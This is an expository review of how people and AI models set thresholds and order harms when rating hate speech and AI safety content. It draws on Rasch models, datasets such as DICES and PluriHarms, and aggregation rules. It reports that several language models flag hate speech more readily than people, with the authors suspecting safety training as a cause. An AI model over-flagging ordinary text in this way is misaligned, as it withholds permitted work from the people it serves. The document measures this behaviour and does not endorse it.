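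The original version of the paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), lists the positions of the questions. They run from −2.62 for negative sentiment and −2.26 for disrespect up to 2.22 for violence and 3.11 for genocide, with the hate speech question at 0.86. One comment that called a group of people cockroaches scored 1.51. For questions with two possible answers, the model gives these chances of a "yes":

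| Rater's threshold | Hate speech? | Calls for violence? | Calls for genocide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (strict) | 84% | 57% | 35% |
| 0 | 66% | 33% | 17% |
| 1 (lenient) | 41% | 15% | 7% |

The ten questions capture differences that a single label misses. Raters' agreement on the hate speech question alone correlated at only 0.60 with the comments' scores.

### How far human thresholds spread

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the raters' thresholds, so about 94% of the variance in the estimates reflects real differences between raters and 6% reflects estimation error. The standard deviation of the real thresholds is therefore about four times the typical error ($\sqrt{0.94/0.06} \approx 4$), which is enough to sort raters into five or six distinct levels of strictness. But each rater could answer up to 260 questions, which keeps the errors small, so even a moderate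 spread in logits could produce a reliability this high.

The figure also covers only 7,619 of the original 11,143 raters. Kennedy and colleagues removed people with extreme thresholds, people who finished too fast and people whose answers fitted the model badly. Removing people with extreme thresholds narrows the spread. Removing people whose answers fitted badly matters for the assumption that raters share the same order, because someone who carefully ranks comments in an unusual order can fit as badly as someone who clicks at random.

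The model assumes that raters rank comments in the same order by hatefulness, because it requires that a more hateful comment always be more likely to get a more hateful answer, whoever rates it. When the model fits poorly, researchers in the Rasch tradition look for a fault in the questions or the raters instead of making the model more flexible.

Raw agreement was low. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), which describes the finished dataset, reports values of Krippendorff's alpha mostly below 0.5. Kennedy and colleagues argue that this is no cause for alarm, since raters with very different thresholds should give different answers to the same question. Different thresholds can produce a low alpha, but it could equally come from raters who order comments differently.

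### Nine language models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same ten questions to nine language models and placed the models on the human scale, so each model's threshold can be compared with those of human raters. They used 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings.

All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they reported signs of hate more readily. The table also gives each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, and its threshold when it answered the ten questions one at a time instead of all together.

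| Model | Threshold | Capability | Threshold, one question at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 47.9 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 57.2 | −0.40 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 41.9 | −1.03 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 46.8 | −0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 46.5 | −0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 51.5 | −0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 38.6 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 33.3 | −0.67 |
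| Llama 3.3 70B | below −1 | 14.5 | below −1 |

Compared with a rater whose threshold is 0, GPT-5.4 has about 1.2 times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, and GPT-OSS 120B has about 2.1 times the odds.

More capable models tended to flag less. Across 33 models, capability and threshold had a correlation of 0.52, so capability accounts for about a quarter of the variation in threshold. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that better models may make finer judgments, that training methods may have changed over time, or that more of the recent models reason before answering. These explanations can't be separated with this data because newer models are usually also more capable. The 33 models also aren't fully independent evidence, since eight are versions of Claude.

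### What happens when the questions change order

The first eight questions in the original list run from the comment's general sentiment to genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed these eight, so that genocide came first, and left the last two questions where they were. Most models' thresholds rose, but the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable of the nine models: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5.

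For these four models, the odds of choosing the milder of two neighbouring answers rose by a factor of 1.31 (MiniMax) to 1.84 (GPT-OSS). The larger change equals 0.61 logits and moves GPT-OSS, the second-strictest model, from −0.76 to about −0.15. This made it about as lenient as GPT-5.4 had been with the original order, although the comments and the wording of the questions were the same.

MiniMax moved about as far in the other direction when it answered one question at a time. The ranking of the models was fairly stable between the two formats, with a correlation of 0.85, but a developer who cares about one model can't rely on that stability. A model's threshold depends on both the model and its prompt, so anyone who edits the prompt should estimate the threshold again.

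### Stricter on one question, more lenient on another

To test whether one threshold per rater is enough, researchers add an interaction, a term that lets a rater's threshold change with the question or with the kind of comment. For rater $r$ and question $i$, the threshold becomes

$$t_{r,i} = t_r + m_{r,i}$$

If the rater applies the same standard throughout, every $m_{r,i}$ should be close to 0. A negative value means the rater is stricter on that question than their overall threshold predicts, and a positive value means more lenient.

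Sachdeva and Boudol estimated 90 of these terms, one for each combination of model and question, and found 30 statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about nine at p < 0.1, the loosest threshold they mark. All nine models were stricter than expected on the plain hate speech question but generally more lenient than expected on dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

Two comments illustrate the difference. One crudely told an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people but only 22% of models (two of the nine) labelled it dehumanising. The other described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models labelled it a call for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models labelled it a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol think models answer the questions about extreme speech more literally than people do, but label almost any negative remark near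 a mention of an identity group "hate speech". They suspect safety training causes the second tendency.

So whether models are stricter than people depends partly on the question asked. A developer who collected only yes/no hate speech labels would see a larger gap than the overall thresholds suggest, and one who asked only about genocide might see a smaller gap or even find that people are stricter than models.

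People's answers also vary across questions in ways that one threshold doesn't capture. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that raters of different ages and personalities had different patterns of answers to a set of questions about hate speech. Its test, strict invariance, also requires every group's answers to be equally noisy, so a failure doesn't prove that the groups' thresholds differ.

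These interactions don't by themselves make raters disagree about the order of comments. A model that is 0.5 logits stricter on the hate speech question is 0.5 logits stricter for every comment, so the order stays the same.

### Different thresholds for different targets

Interactions with a comment's target are a more serious problem for the shared-order assumption, because they move some comments relative to others. With these interactions, the threshold is $t_r + b_{r,g}$, where $g$ is the group the comment is about.

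Suppose a model has an overall threshold of −0.5 but is 0.3 logits stricter about comments on Muslims and 0.3 logits more lenient about comments on gay people. Comment M, about Muslims, has a human score of 1.0. Comment G, about gay people, has a score of 1.4. On the hate speech question, a person with a threshold of 0 who treats all groups alike has these chances of saying yes:

| Rater | Comment M | Comment G |
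|---|---|---|
| Person | 53% | 63% |
| Model | 72% | 68% |

The person is more likely to flag G than M, and the reverse is true for the model. Making the model more lenient overall would lower its probability of flagging each one but wouldn't change which is higher.

Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether models' thresholds varied with the group a comment was about, using 5,990 comments about 14 groups. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 had significant interactions, while chance alone would produce about 13 at the loosest significance level. All nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims, and most did for comments about Jewish people. Thresholds were generally higher for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable ones had lower thresholds. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 varied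 most from group to group.

The count of 82 is evidence that these differences exist, but they may be small, because many of the tests used thousands of answers, enough to make a small shift statistically significant. More than 80% of the human raters behind the baseline identified as white, so a model can depart from this scale because its judgments are closer to those of people who were scarce in the sample.

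As with Dora and Emil, who had different thresholds for sexual and violent content, we can't tell from the labels whether a model ranks comments about Muslims as more hateful or applies a stricter threshold to them. The wording of the questions slightly favours the first explanation, because they are about what a comment expresses, not whether anyone should remove it. Comparison labels for pairs like M and G would be a better test.

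### People rating comments about their own group

Human raters' thresholds depend on the target too. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, fitted one Rasch model to ratings of comments about Black people and another to ratings of comments about white people, keeping the questions at the same positions in both. They then compared the two thresholds for each of 4,276 people who had rated both kinds of comment.

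The median Black rater's threshold was 0.35 logits lower for comments about Black people, which multiplies the odds of rating a comment as more hateful by 1.42 for comments with equal scores. For the median white rater the factor was 0.97, almost no difference. But white raters made up most of the sample and so largely set the baseline, so their figure would probably be near 1 anyway. The gap between the two groups is more informative than either figure alone.

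Thresholds varied widely within both racial groups, so race is a poor guide to an individual rater's thresholds. Comments about Black people also tended to get stricter ratings from liberals than from conservatives, from non-religious people than from Christians, from women than from men, and from queer people than from straight people. Income and education made no significant difference.

A wider analysis covered eight racial categories and 55,603 ratings. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were significantly more likely to see hate in comments about their own group. Latinx raters were not, although the analysis included many of their ratings.

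For most raters, the difference between targets was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that they used the same threshold for every target, because each person rated just 26 comments and few of those concerned any one group. We can therefore detect the pattern in a group of raters with far fewer ratings per person than we would need to correct for it in one person.

Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because they don't think these comments have a single correct rating. They warn against giving minority raters all the comments about their own group, and would rather train majority raters to notice what minority raters notice. That recommendation depends on the judgment that the stricter ratings are better informed. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for this judgment, reporting that raters who identify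 with a comment's subject give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen ones.

### Why one threshold per rater is not enough

When a rater's threshold depends on the target of a comment, a single estimate averages over targets, so it depends on which comments the rater saw. Suppose a rater has a threshold of −0.4 for comments about Black people and 0 for comments about white people. A batch with equal numbers of each would give an estimate of about −0.2, and a batch with three times as many comments about Black people as about white people would give about −0.3. The rater would seem stricter in the second batch, and neither estimate would predict their labels well for either kind of comment.

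The comments' scores can be wrong too. Correcting for each rater's overall threshold removes differences in general strictness, but not differences that appear only for comments about some groups. If mostly white raters score the comments about Black people, those comments will still get lower scores than Black raters would have given them. A classifier trained on the corrected scores would then reproduce that difference.

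A separate threshold for each rater and target would solve this in principle, but 14 target groups would require 14 thresholds per rater. That is feasible for an AI model that can label thousands of comments. For people, partial pooling could estimate how each group of raters treats each kind of comment and let an individual's estimate differ from the group's only when that person has labeled enough comments to justify it.

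### What a rank correlation of 0.92 establishes

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the nine models' ratings alone. The models' scores for the 5,990 comments had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human scores. This is good evidence that the models, taken together, put hate speech in broadly the same order as people do, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether they draw the same lines.

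A rank correlation of 0.92 also leaves room for many disagreements about order. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, the two scales order about one pair of comments in eight differently. Most of those pairs will have similar scores, but moderators often have to decide about comments that are close together. Some of the mismatch is error in the human scores. With a reliability of 0.94, they couldn't correlate above about 0.97 even with a perfect measure of the same thing.

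The comments were also unusually varied because Kennedy and colleagues deliberately collected extra examples from both ends of the scale. This variety raises the correlation, as it did for Robinson and Kurzban's 24 crimes. If the comments had been spread half as widely, with mismatches of the same size, the rank correlation would have been about 0.75.

Finally, the 0.92 correlation is between two averages. Averaging nine models partly cancels out their individual peculiarities, so any single model may match the human order less well. Shifts of a few tenths of a logit for particular groups would also barely change the correlation, because the comments' scores range from −8 to +5. The 0.92 correlation is therefore compatible with the 82 significant interactions. The order is mostly shared, with systematic exceptions that a single overall correlation does not reveal.

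### From hate speech to AI responses

Sachdeva and Boudol tested only hate speech, almost all of it in English, and took one answer from each model per comment. Their methods would work for AI responses, as would the precaution of checking whether a rater's threshold changes with the prompt or topic, but the thresholds themselves are much less likely to apply.

We can't conclude that AI models are stricter than people about harm in general. When Movva and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of chatbot conversations with people's, GPT-4 was often stricter about stereotypes but more lenient about bland medical, legal and personal advice. If other models are similar, their low thresholds for hate speech may be specific to text about identity groups.

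A shared order of harms may also be harder to find in AI safety ratings. The researchers chose the ten hate speech questions to describe steps along one path from disrespect to genocide. Weapons, self-harm, privacy and medical advice don't lie along a single path, and raters applying a safety policy that covers them also have to guess what a user might do with a response.

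## What studies of AI safety ratings show

AI safety policies cover many kinds of harm, including sexual images, drug advice and stereotypes, so raters who apply them have more room than hate speech raters to order harms differently. Researchers have published several large sets of safety ratings, usually to show how much raters agree or which groups give higher scores. Some of these data can also help show whether raters differ in their thresholds for "unsafe" or in their order of harms.

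### Two measures for graded scores

Mishra and colleagues let each rater perceive harm in a personal way. If $V_i$ is the true harm severity of item $i$, rater $j$ perceives it as

$$V_i^j = f_j(V_i)$$

where $f_j$ is the rater's perception function. The rater then turns the perceived severity into a score. If every $f_j$ always rose with true severity, all raters would share one order of harms and could differ only in how they used the scale. Mishra and colleagues do describe the influence of true severity as monotonic. But they also read poor results on their measures as a sign that a rater's perception differs from the reference, so they evidently mean to allow for ordering disagreements too.

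Nobody can observe an item's true severity, so researchers compare each rater's scores with a reference that marks items safe or unsafe. The reference can come from trained raters who follow written guidelines, or from the other raters in the crowd.

Their first measure, monotonic precision area (MPA), starts from the share of items at each score that the reference marks unsafe, called the precision of that score. If higher scores mean more harm, precision should rise from each score to the next. For scores from 0 to $K$, MPA adds up the rises:

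$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\Big(\text{prec}(s) - \max_{j \le i}\text{prec}(j)\Big)$$

$M$ is the largest possible total, so the result is at most 1. Each score is compared with the highest precision reached so far, so the rater loses points whenever precision falls.

The second measure, weighted recall area (WRA), is

$$\text{WRA} = \sum_{s} P(\text{score} = s \mid \text{unsafe}) \times P(\text{score} < s \mid \text{safe})$$

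WRA is the probability that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one. It is the same as AUC, except that ties count as half in AUC and zero in WRA.

Suppose Nora and Otto score twenty images from 0 to 3, and the reference marks ten of them unsafe.

| Score | Nora: safe images | Nora: unsafe images | Nora: precision | Otto: safe images | Otto: unsafe images | Otto: precision |
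|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

WRA is 0.91 for Nora and 0.90 for Otto, so they separate safe from unsafe images about equally well. But MPA is 0.90 for Nora and 0.56 for Otto, because an image Otto scores 3 is no more likely to be unsafe than one he scores 1.

Simulations by Mishra and colleagues partly support treating MPA as a measure of order and WRA as a measure of threshold. When they shifted many of the simulated raters' scores downwards, WRA fell a lot and MPA hardly changed. When the raters gave 0 to everything except the worst items and scored those at random, MPA fell and WRA hardly changed.

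However, a rater's cut-offs can affect both measures. For example, a strict rater might give 0 to the ten safe images and spread 1, 2 and 3 correctly over the unsafe ones, from mildest to worst. This rater's order is perfect, but MPA is only 0.75 because a yes/no reference doesn't separate milder unsafe images from worse ones. A lenient rater who gives 0 to both the safe images and the five mildest unsafe ones also has a perfect order, but a WRA of 0.5.

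### Groups of people rating AI-generated images

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to data from *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), for which Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, along with the prompts that produced them, and scored each image from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Five raters trained in safety policy had already labelled every image.

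Measured against the trained raters, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to that of other groups. These are the results for sexual images:

| Raters | MPA | WRA |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.62 |

East Asian raters had the highest WRA in the table and the second-lowest MPA. They separated safe from unsafe images as well as any other group, but their finer scores followed the trained raters' labels less closely.

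When the reference came from the rest of the crowd instead, Black groups had the lowest MPA and WRA. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the written guidelines cover harms that marginalised groups notice but the crowd as a whole overlooks.

These results describe groups and may not hold for individuals. Each of the 30 groups gave only about one score per image, from whichever of its twenty or so members saw it. If the members rank images identically but have different thresholds, a strict member can give a mild image a 3 while a lenient member gives a worse image a 1. A group could therefore have a low MPA just because its members' thresholds vary a lot.

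The groups clearly differed in their average harm scores. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same data, gives averages of 1.20 for Black raters and 0.77 for white raters when raters were asked how harmful they themselves found an image. When they were asked how harmful others would find it, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15, so the gap shrank by about half. Part of the apparent difference in strictness therefore depended on whom the raters had in mind.

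The crowd and the trained raters also disagreed in ways that a change of threshold couldn't fix. The crowd often saw harm in images involving bias that the trained raters had called safe, but little harm in many violent images that the trained raters had called unsafe. A stricter crowd would match the trained raters better on violence but worse on bias. As with Dora and Emil, the two groups could have a different order of harms or separate thresholds for each category.

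Overall agreement was low, with a reliability coefficient of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was partly because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that had divided the trained raters. Images that all five trained raters had called unsafe made up 44% of the original collection but 5.5% of the final set.

This design is much better for estimating thresholds than for testing order. Fifty scores are enough to estimate roughly how strict a rater is, and the images put the raters on a common scale. But two raters from different groups share only two or three images on average, which leaves almost no chance of finding a crossing pair between them. The crowd also gave no safe/unsafe labels, so we know who scored high but not which score each person considered unsafe.

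These raters' comments are another reason to doubt that they all used one scale of harm. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 5,372 comments and found that raters often mentioned distorted faces, poor image quality or a mismatch between the prompt and the picture when explaining why an image was harmful. Someone who counts an unsettling distortion as a harm will rank images differently from someone who ignores it. But a third of the raters left no comments, so we can't tell how common such reasoning was.

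### Should all raters share a scale?

Mishra and colleagues object to item response models, such as the Rasch and graded response models. These models assume that every rater's scores rise with one common scale of harm. If a group perceives harm differently, the model counts the difference as misfit or leftover error, so a legitimate view can look like bad rating.

A common scale arguably makes it easier to find raters whose strictness varies by topic. Analysts can check how well each rater fits the scale and add interactions that let a rater's threshold vary by topic, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for hate speech. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) does something similar for people who score the performance of AI agents. One reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations below another on response delays but only 0.13 below on the structure of the conversation. The paper used a model that measures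 strictness and concluded that a single correction for strictness would not work.

The alternative measures also need a reference common to all raters. When Black groups score low against the crowd's labels, that is also a kind of misfit, and it doesn't show whether the group orders harms differently, has a different threshold for "unsafe" or has more varied members. In the image data, WRA closely tracked the graded response model's discrimination, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' ratings of toxic comments, while MPA added new information.

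The objection is stronger when raters have no dominant view. If every rater orders harms differently, the common scale is an average that describes none of them, and in the model's results the raters may all appear noisy but fit equally well. Analysts can also detect only the interactions they think to include. A common scale is therefore a reasonable starting assumption if analysts publish the misfit and treat large interactions as findings.

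### PluriHarms

In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings. The scale ran from 0 (for example, a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). The researchers deliberately chose borderline prompts, with 64% coming from the middle three levels of the eleven-level scale they used to generate them.

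Every rater scored every prompt, so we can compare any two raters' full rankings and separate how high each person scores overall from how they order the prompts. But each person scored each prompt only once, so the differences in order include slips. As with the images, raters gave no safe/unsafe labels, so we can identify who scores high but not where that person draws the line for "unsafe".

Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher scores overall, and people who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. Such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, but that figure doesn't measure how much raters differ in overall strictness, because people with the same traits can still differ in it.

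They also found that some traits changed how much weight people gave to particular kinds of harm. For example, people who valued authority and power over universal concern for others reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to harm to children. Such differences can lead two people to rank the same two prompts in opposite orders, so they are evidence of disagreement about the order of harms. The effects were small, with standardised coefficients of about 0.03.

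AI models predicted a person's later scores better when given that person's earlier ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1's average error was 0.254 when given the group's average scores for 100 prompts, and 0.196 when given one person's own scores for them. The improvement may reflect that person's particular order of harms, or just a tendency to score high. A simple check would be to add each person's usual distance from the group average to the group prediction. If that closed most of the gap in error, the improvement came mainly from how high or low each person usually scores.

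### The DICES conversations

DICES, a set of conversations between people and a chatbot, is better suited to studying thresholds because it contains safe/unsafe judgments. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that 123 people in the United States labelled all 350 conversations in one part of the collection, DICES-350. They answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political views and policy violations, and a "yes" to any of them marked the conversation as unsafe.

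We can therefore look for crossing pairs between any two of these raters. (In the larger part, DICES-990, each rater saw only some of the conversations.) The main weakness is again that nobody labelled a conversation twice. Aroyo and colleagues also removed 19 raters for low-quality work, including people who gave every conversation the same label. Some of those people may have been careless, but a very strict or very lenient rater would also give every conversation the same label.

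Movva and colleagues, who used 112 of the raters, report that the typical rater's labels had a correlation of only 0.51 with the group average. But when they split the raters into two random halves, the averages of the halves had a correlation of 0.95. The group's average judgment of which conversations are worse is therefore very consistent, even though individual raters differ considerably.

From the second figure we can estimate how well two individual raters agree. If the averages of two groups of 56 people correlate at 0.95, then two single people correlate at about

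$$\frac{0.95}{56 - 55 \times 0.95} = 0.25$$

Different thresholds alone could produce a correlation this low, but they would have to be extremely far apart. If two raters share an order, make no slips and flag shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the conversations, with $p_1$ the larger, the correlation between their labels is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p_2)}}$$

This equals 0.25 when one rater flags 80% of the conversations and the other flags 20%. A typical pair of raters is unlikely to differ by that much, so slips, disagreements about the order of harms, or both probably explain much of the low agreement.

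Movva and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4 gives clearer evidence of a difference in order. Only the majority flagged 27 of the conversations, and only GPT-4 flagged another 21, which makes 27 × 21 = 567 crossing pairs. Random slips would occur across all topics, but 17 of the 27 involved requests for advice, and 15 of the 21 involved stereotypes or mild replies to hateful remarks. GPT-4 either orders these harms differently from the majority or has different thresholds for them.

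*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) fits statistical models to both parts of DICES and finds that the effects of raters' demographics vary with the content of a conversation, including how harmful it is. This doesn't prove that groups rank conversations differently, because one group might react more sharply than another as harm increases and still put the conversations in the same order.

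Raters can give similar scores and still disagree about which response is more harmful. If one rater gives two responses a 2 and a 3 and another gives them a 3 and a 2, they rank the responses in opposite orders even though their scores are only one point apart. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people scored the harmfulness of AI responses on a five-point scale, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The paper concludes that raters did not differ fundamentally in how they interpreted harm. That is plausible for the scale as a whole, but the raters may still have disagreed about the order.

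### What AI raters' labels reveal about their policies

AI models that act as raters can also differ in both ways. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compares three models that looked for safety failures in conversations about mental health. The table shows the share of chatbot turns that each model counted as failures on two of the paper's tests.

| Type of failure | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
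| Poor respect for boundaries | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Unsafe advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

Gemini flagged the fewest failures of both types, as a generally lenient rater would. GPT-5 was stricter than Claude about boundaries but more lenient about advice, so no single adjustment would make their ratings match.

Oesterling and colleagues developed a method for explaining such differences. They had five models from the GPT and Qwen families label answers about drugs and weapons from the *BeaverTails* dataset. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the answers. They then built a simple imitation of each model's behaviour, called an annotator policy model.

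To build one, they list which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each answer. One version of the policy model then predicts a rater's label with

$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} = b + \sum_c w_c x_c, \qquad w_c \ge 0$$

where $x_c$ is 1 if concept $c$ appears and 0 if it does not. The weights $w_c$ show how much each concept counts towards "unsafe", and $b$ sets how much evidence the rater needs. Two raters with the same weights but different values of $b$ have a threshold disagreement. If their weights differ, they may order answers differently. On new *BeaverTails* answers, this version correctly predicted 73% to 82% of the five models' labels.

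The other version is a set of rules, and an answer counts as unsafe if any of them applies. Oesterling and colleagues tested both versions on two artificial raters, made by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe for one and drugs as safe for the other. The policy models correctly showed that the first rater reacted to drugs and the second to weapons. These two raters would produce many crossing pairs, since each flags answers that the other passes.

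A rule that only one rater uses doesn't by itself show that the raters order harms differently. If a strict rater has all of a lenient rater's rules plus a few more, the strict rater flags everything the lenient one does, and the two may still share the same order. To show a difference in order, we need rules that lead each rater to flag something the other passes.

Oesterling and colleagues also applied the method to human raters' labels in DICES, looking for rules that individual raters used but a safety expert did not. Some raters flagged conversations because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The first group had misread the task, and the others were applying standards that the instructions didn't clearly address,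 but counting flags alone would make all of them look strict.

### A model that ranks well and labels badly

A rater can also rank items correctly but put the line for "unsafe" in the wrong place. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) tested 14 small AI models on pairs of photographs, with the same request for both photographs in a pair. In one pair, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. The safe photograph shows a rail yard from above, and the unsafe one was taken from the track.

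One of the models, Qwen3.5-2B, gave the safe scene an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the unsafe scene 26.9%. It ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe, because both probabilities were below 50%. Across 600 pairs, it gave the unsafe scene the higher probability 88.0% of the time but labelled both scenes correctly only 40.0% of the time.

The difference of 48 points exaggerates the problem with the threshold. Labelling a pair correctly takes two right answers, while ranking it takes one, so even random scores would rank 50% of pairs correctly and label at most about 25% correctly. Barrios and Barrios therefore compare the ranking rate with the share of single scenes that the model labelled correctly, which was 69.8%. They divide the remaining gap of 18.2 points into three parts:

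| Measure for Qwen3.5-2B | Result | Gain over the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Single scenes labelled correctly with the model's own threshold | 69.8% | |
| Single scenes labelled correctly with the best shared threshold | 79.0% | 9.3 points |
| Random unsafe scene scores above a random safe scene (AUC) | 85.9% | 6.9 points |
| Unsafe scene scores above the safe scene in its own pair | 88.0% | 2.1 points |

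(The gains differ slightly from the results because of rounding.)

The first gain is the threshold part. Moving the line for "unsafe" to the best place would fix these errors without changing the model's ranking. The second gain comes from overlap. Some safe scenes score higher than some unsafe ones, so any single line puts some scenes on the wrong side. A gap of this size is normal even for a good rater, because choosing the worse of two scenes is easier than judging one alone. If the scores for safe and unsafe scenes had followed normal distributions with equal spread, the overlap part would have been about 8 points.

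The last gain comes from pairs that the model orders correctly even though its scores don't compare well across situations. For example, it might give low scores to all scenes with trains and high scores to all scenes with fire. Reward models trained on comparisons within prompts can have the same problem. This gain was too small to distinguish from zero for Qwen3.5-2B, but was clear in 9 of the 14 models.

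The threshold therefore accounted for about half of the 18.2-point gap. That share varied with the model and the instructions. When Barrios and Barrios reworded the prompt, the threshold part of Qwen3.5-2B's gap ranged from 1.5 to 10.3 points.

They also tried to correct the threshold without ground-truth labels, by calling a scene unsafe if it scored above its batch's average. This raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy from 69.8% to 76.9% when half of the scenes were unsafe. But this method flags roughly half of any batch. When every scene was unsafe, it missed 37% to 51% of them, depending on the dataset, when applied to the average scores of two models.

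The unsafe photographs tended to be larger, an unintended clue that let a rule based only on image size label 82.3% of the photographs correctly. Qwen3.5-2B probably didn't rely on size, since its ranking barely changed when the researchers padded all the images to the same dimensions. A bigger limitation is that the audit compares each model with one set of correct labels, so it can show that a model's line for "unsafe" is in the wrong place for that benchmark, but not how two raters with different views of safety would differ.

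Correcting a rater's threshold also doesn't make a chatbot warn its users. Barrios and Barrios gave Qwen3.5-2B 150 of the pairs without asking it to judge safety. It mentioned a risk for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones, although its scores ranked 92% of the pairs correctly.

### How much of the variation is level, and how much is pattern?

Of the studies of safety ratings, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) most directly separates disagreement about how many responses are unsafe from disagreement about which ones are. It analyses labels from a panel of AI models that rated responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, as safe or unsafe. Differences in the models' overall flag rates accounted for 43.8% of the variation in labels, and differences in how they rated particular responses accounted for another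 16.7%.

Level noise was therefore more than twice as large as pattern noise, although Sibony and Sunstein expect pattern noise to be the largest kind in many settings. The real difference may be bigger, because with yes/no labels the calculation counts part of any threshold difference as pattern noise. On this benchmark, a common threshold would have removed a large share of the disagreement between models.

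No study appears to have made the same split directly for people's safety labels. But we can make a rough estimate for the three psychiatrists who scored AI answers to people in distress, because Jafari and colleagues report two different measures of agreement. Let $s$ be the share of variation that comes from real differences between answers and $\ell$ the share that comes from the psychiatrists' levels. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement equals $s$. Krippendorff's alpha ignores who gave which score, so with three raters and many answers it is approximately

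$$\alpha = \frac{s - \ell/3}{1 - \ell/3}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \ell = \frac{3(s - \alpha)}{1 - \alpha}$$

For the severity of potential harm, $s$ was 0.186 and alpha was −0.001, so $\ell$ is about 0.56. Level accounts for roughly 56% of the variation and real differences between answers for 19%. Pattern and slips together account for the remaining 25%, which is still more than the share from the answers. This assumes that Jafari and colleagues calculated alpha by treating the scores as evenly spaced numbers. The ratings also came from three psychiatrists, far too few to generalize to other raters.

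The public dataset DICES-350 would allow a much better estimate. Researchers could fit a model with one threshold per rater and look at where it fails. If a rater flags more political conversations than the model predicts, researchers could split the political conversations into two random halves and check whether the excess appears in both. Slips in one half shouldn't carry over to the other, so an excess in both halves for many raters would be evidence of pattern noise. Researchers could also count crossing pairs between the strictest and most lenient raters, who should have very few if they share an order.

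The same approach would work for PluriHarms after subtracting each rater's average and each prompt's average from the scores. Researchers would also need to account for some raters spreading their scores more widely than others. Neither dataset can show how often raters would reverse their own judgment of a single item. Researchers would have to ask a sample of the raters to judge the same items again to measure that.

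## Choosing one line when raters' thresholds differ

A filter has to block a response or let it through, even when raters disagree. Developers usually decide with a simple rule, such as a majority vote. If the raters share an order of harms, each rule amounts to choosing one threshold, but if they don't, the rule can give contradictory answers.

### What each rule does under a shared order

Suppose five raters rank harms in the same order but have thresholds at severities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. The table shows the line each rule gives, before and after the most lenient rater's threshold moves from 8 to 18.

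| Rule | Line | Line after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if anyone flags it | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe if most raters flag it | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe only if everyone flags it | 8 | 18 |
| Unsafe if the mean score is above 0 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

For the last row, each rater scores a response by how far its severity is above or below their own threshold. The mean score is the severity minus the average threshold, so the line is at 3.6, which matches none of the five raters' thresholds. A response with a severity of 3.3 passes, although three of the five consider it unsafe.

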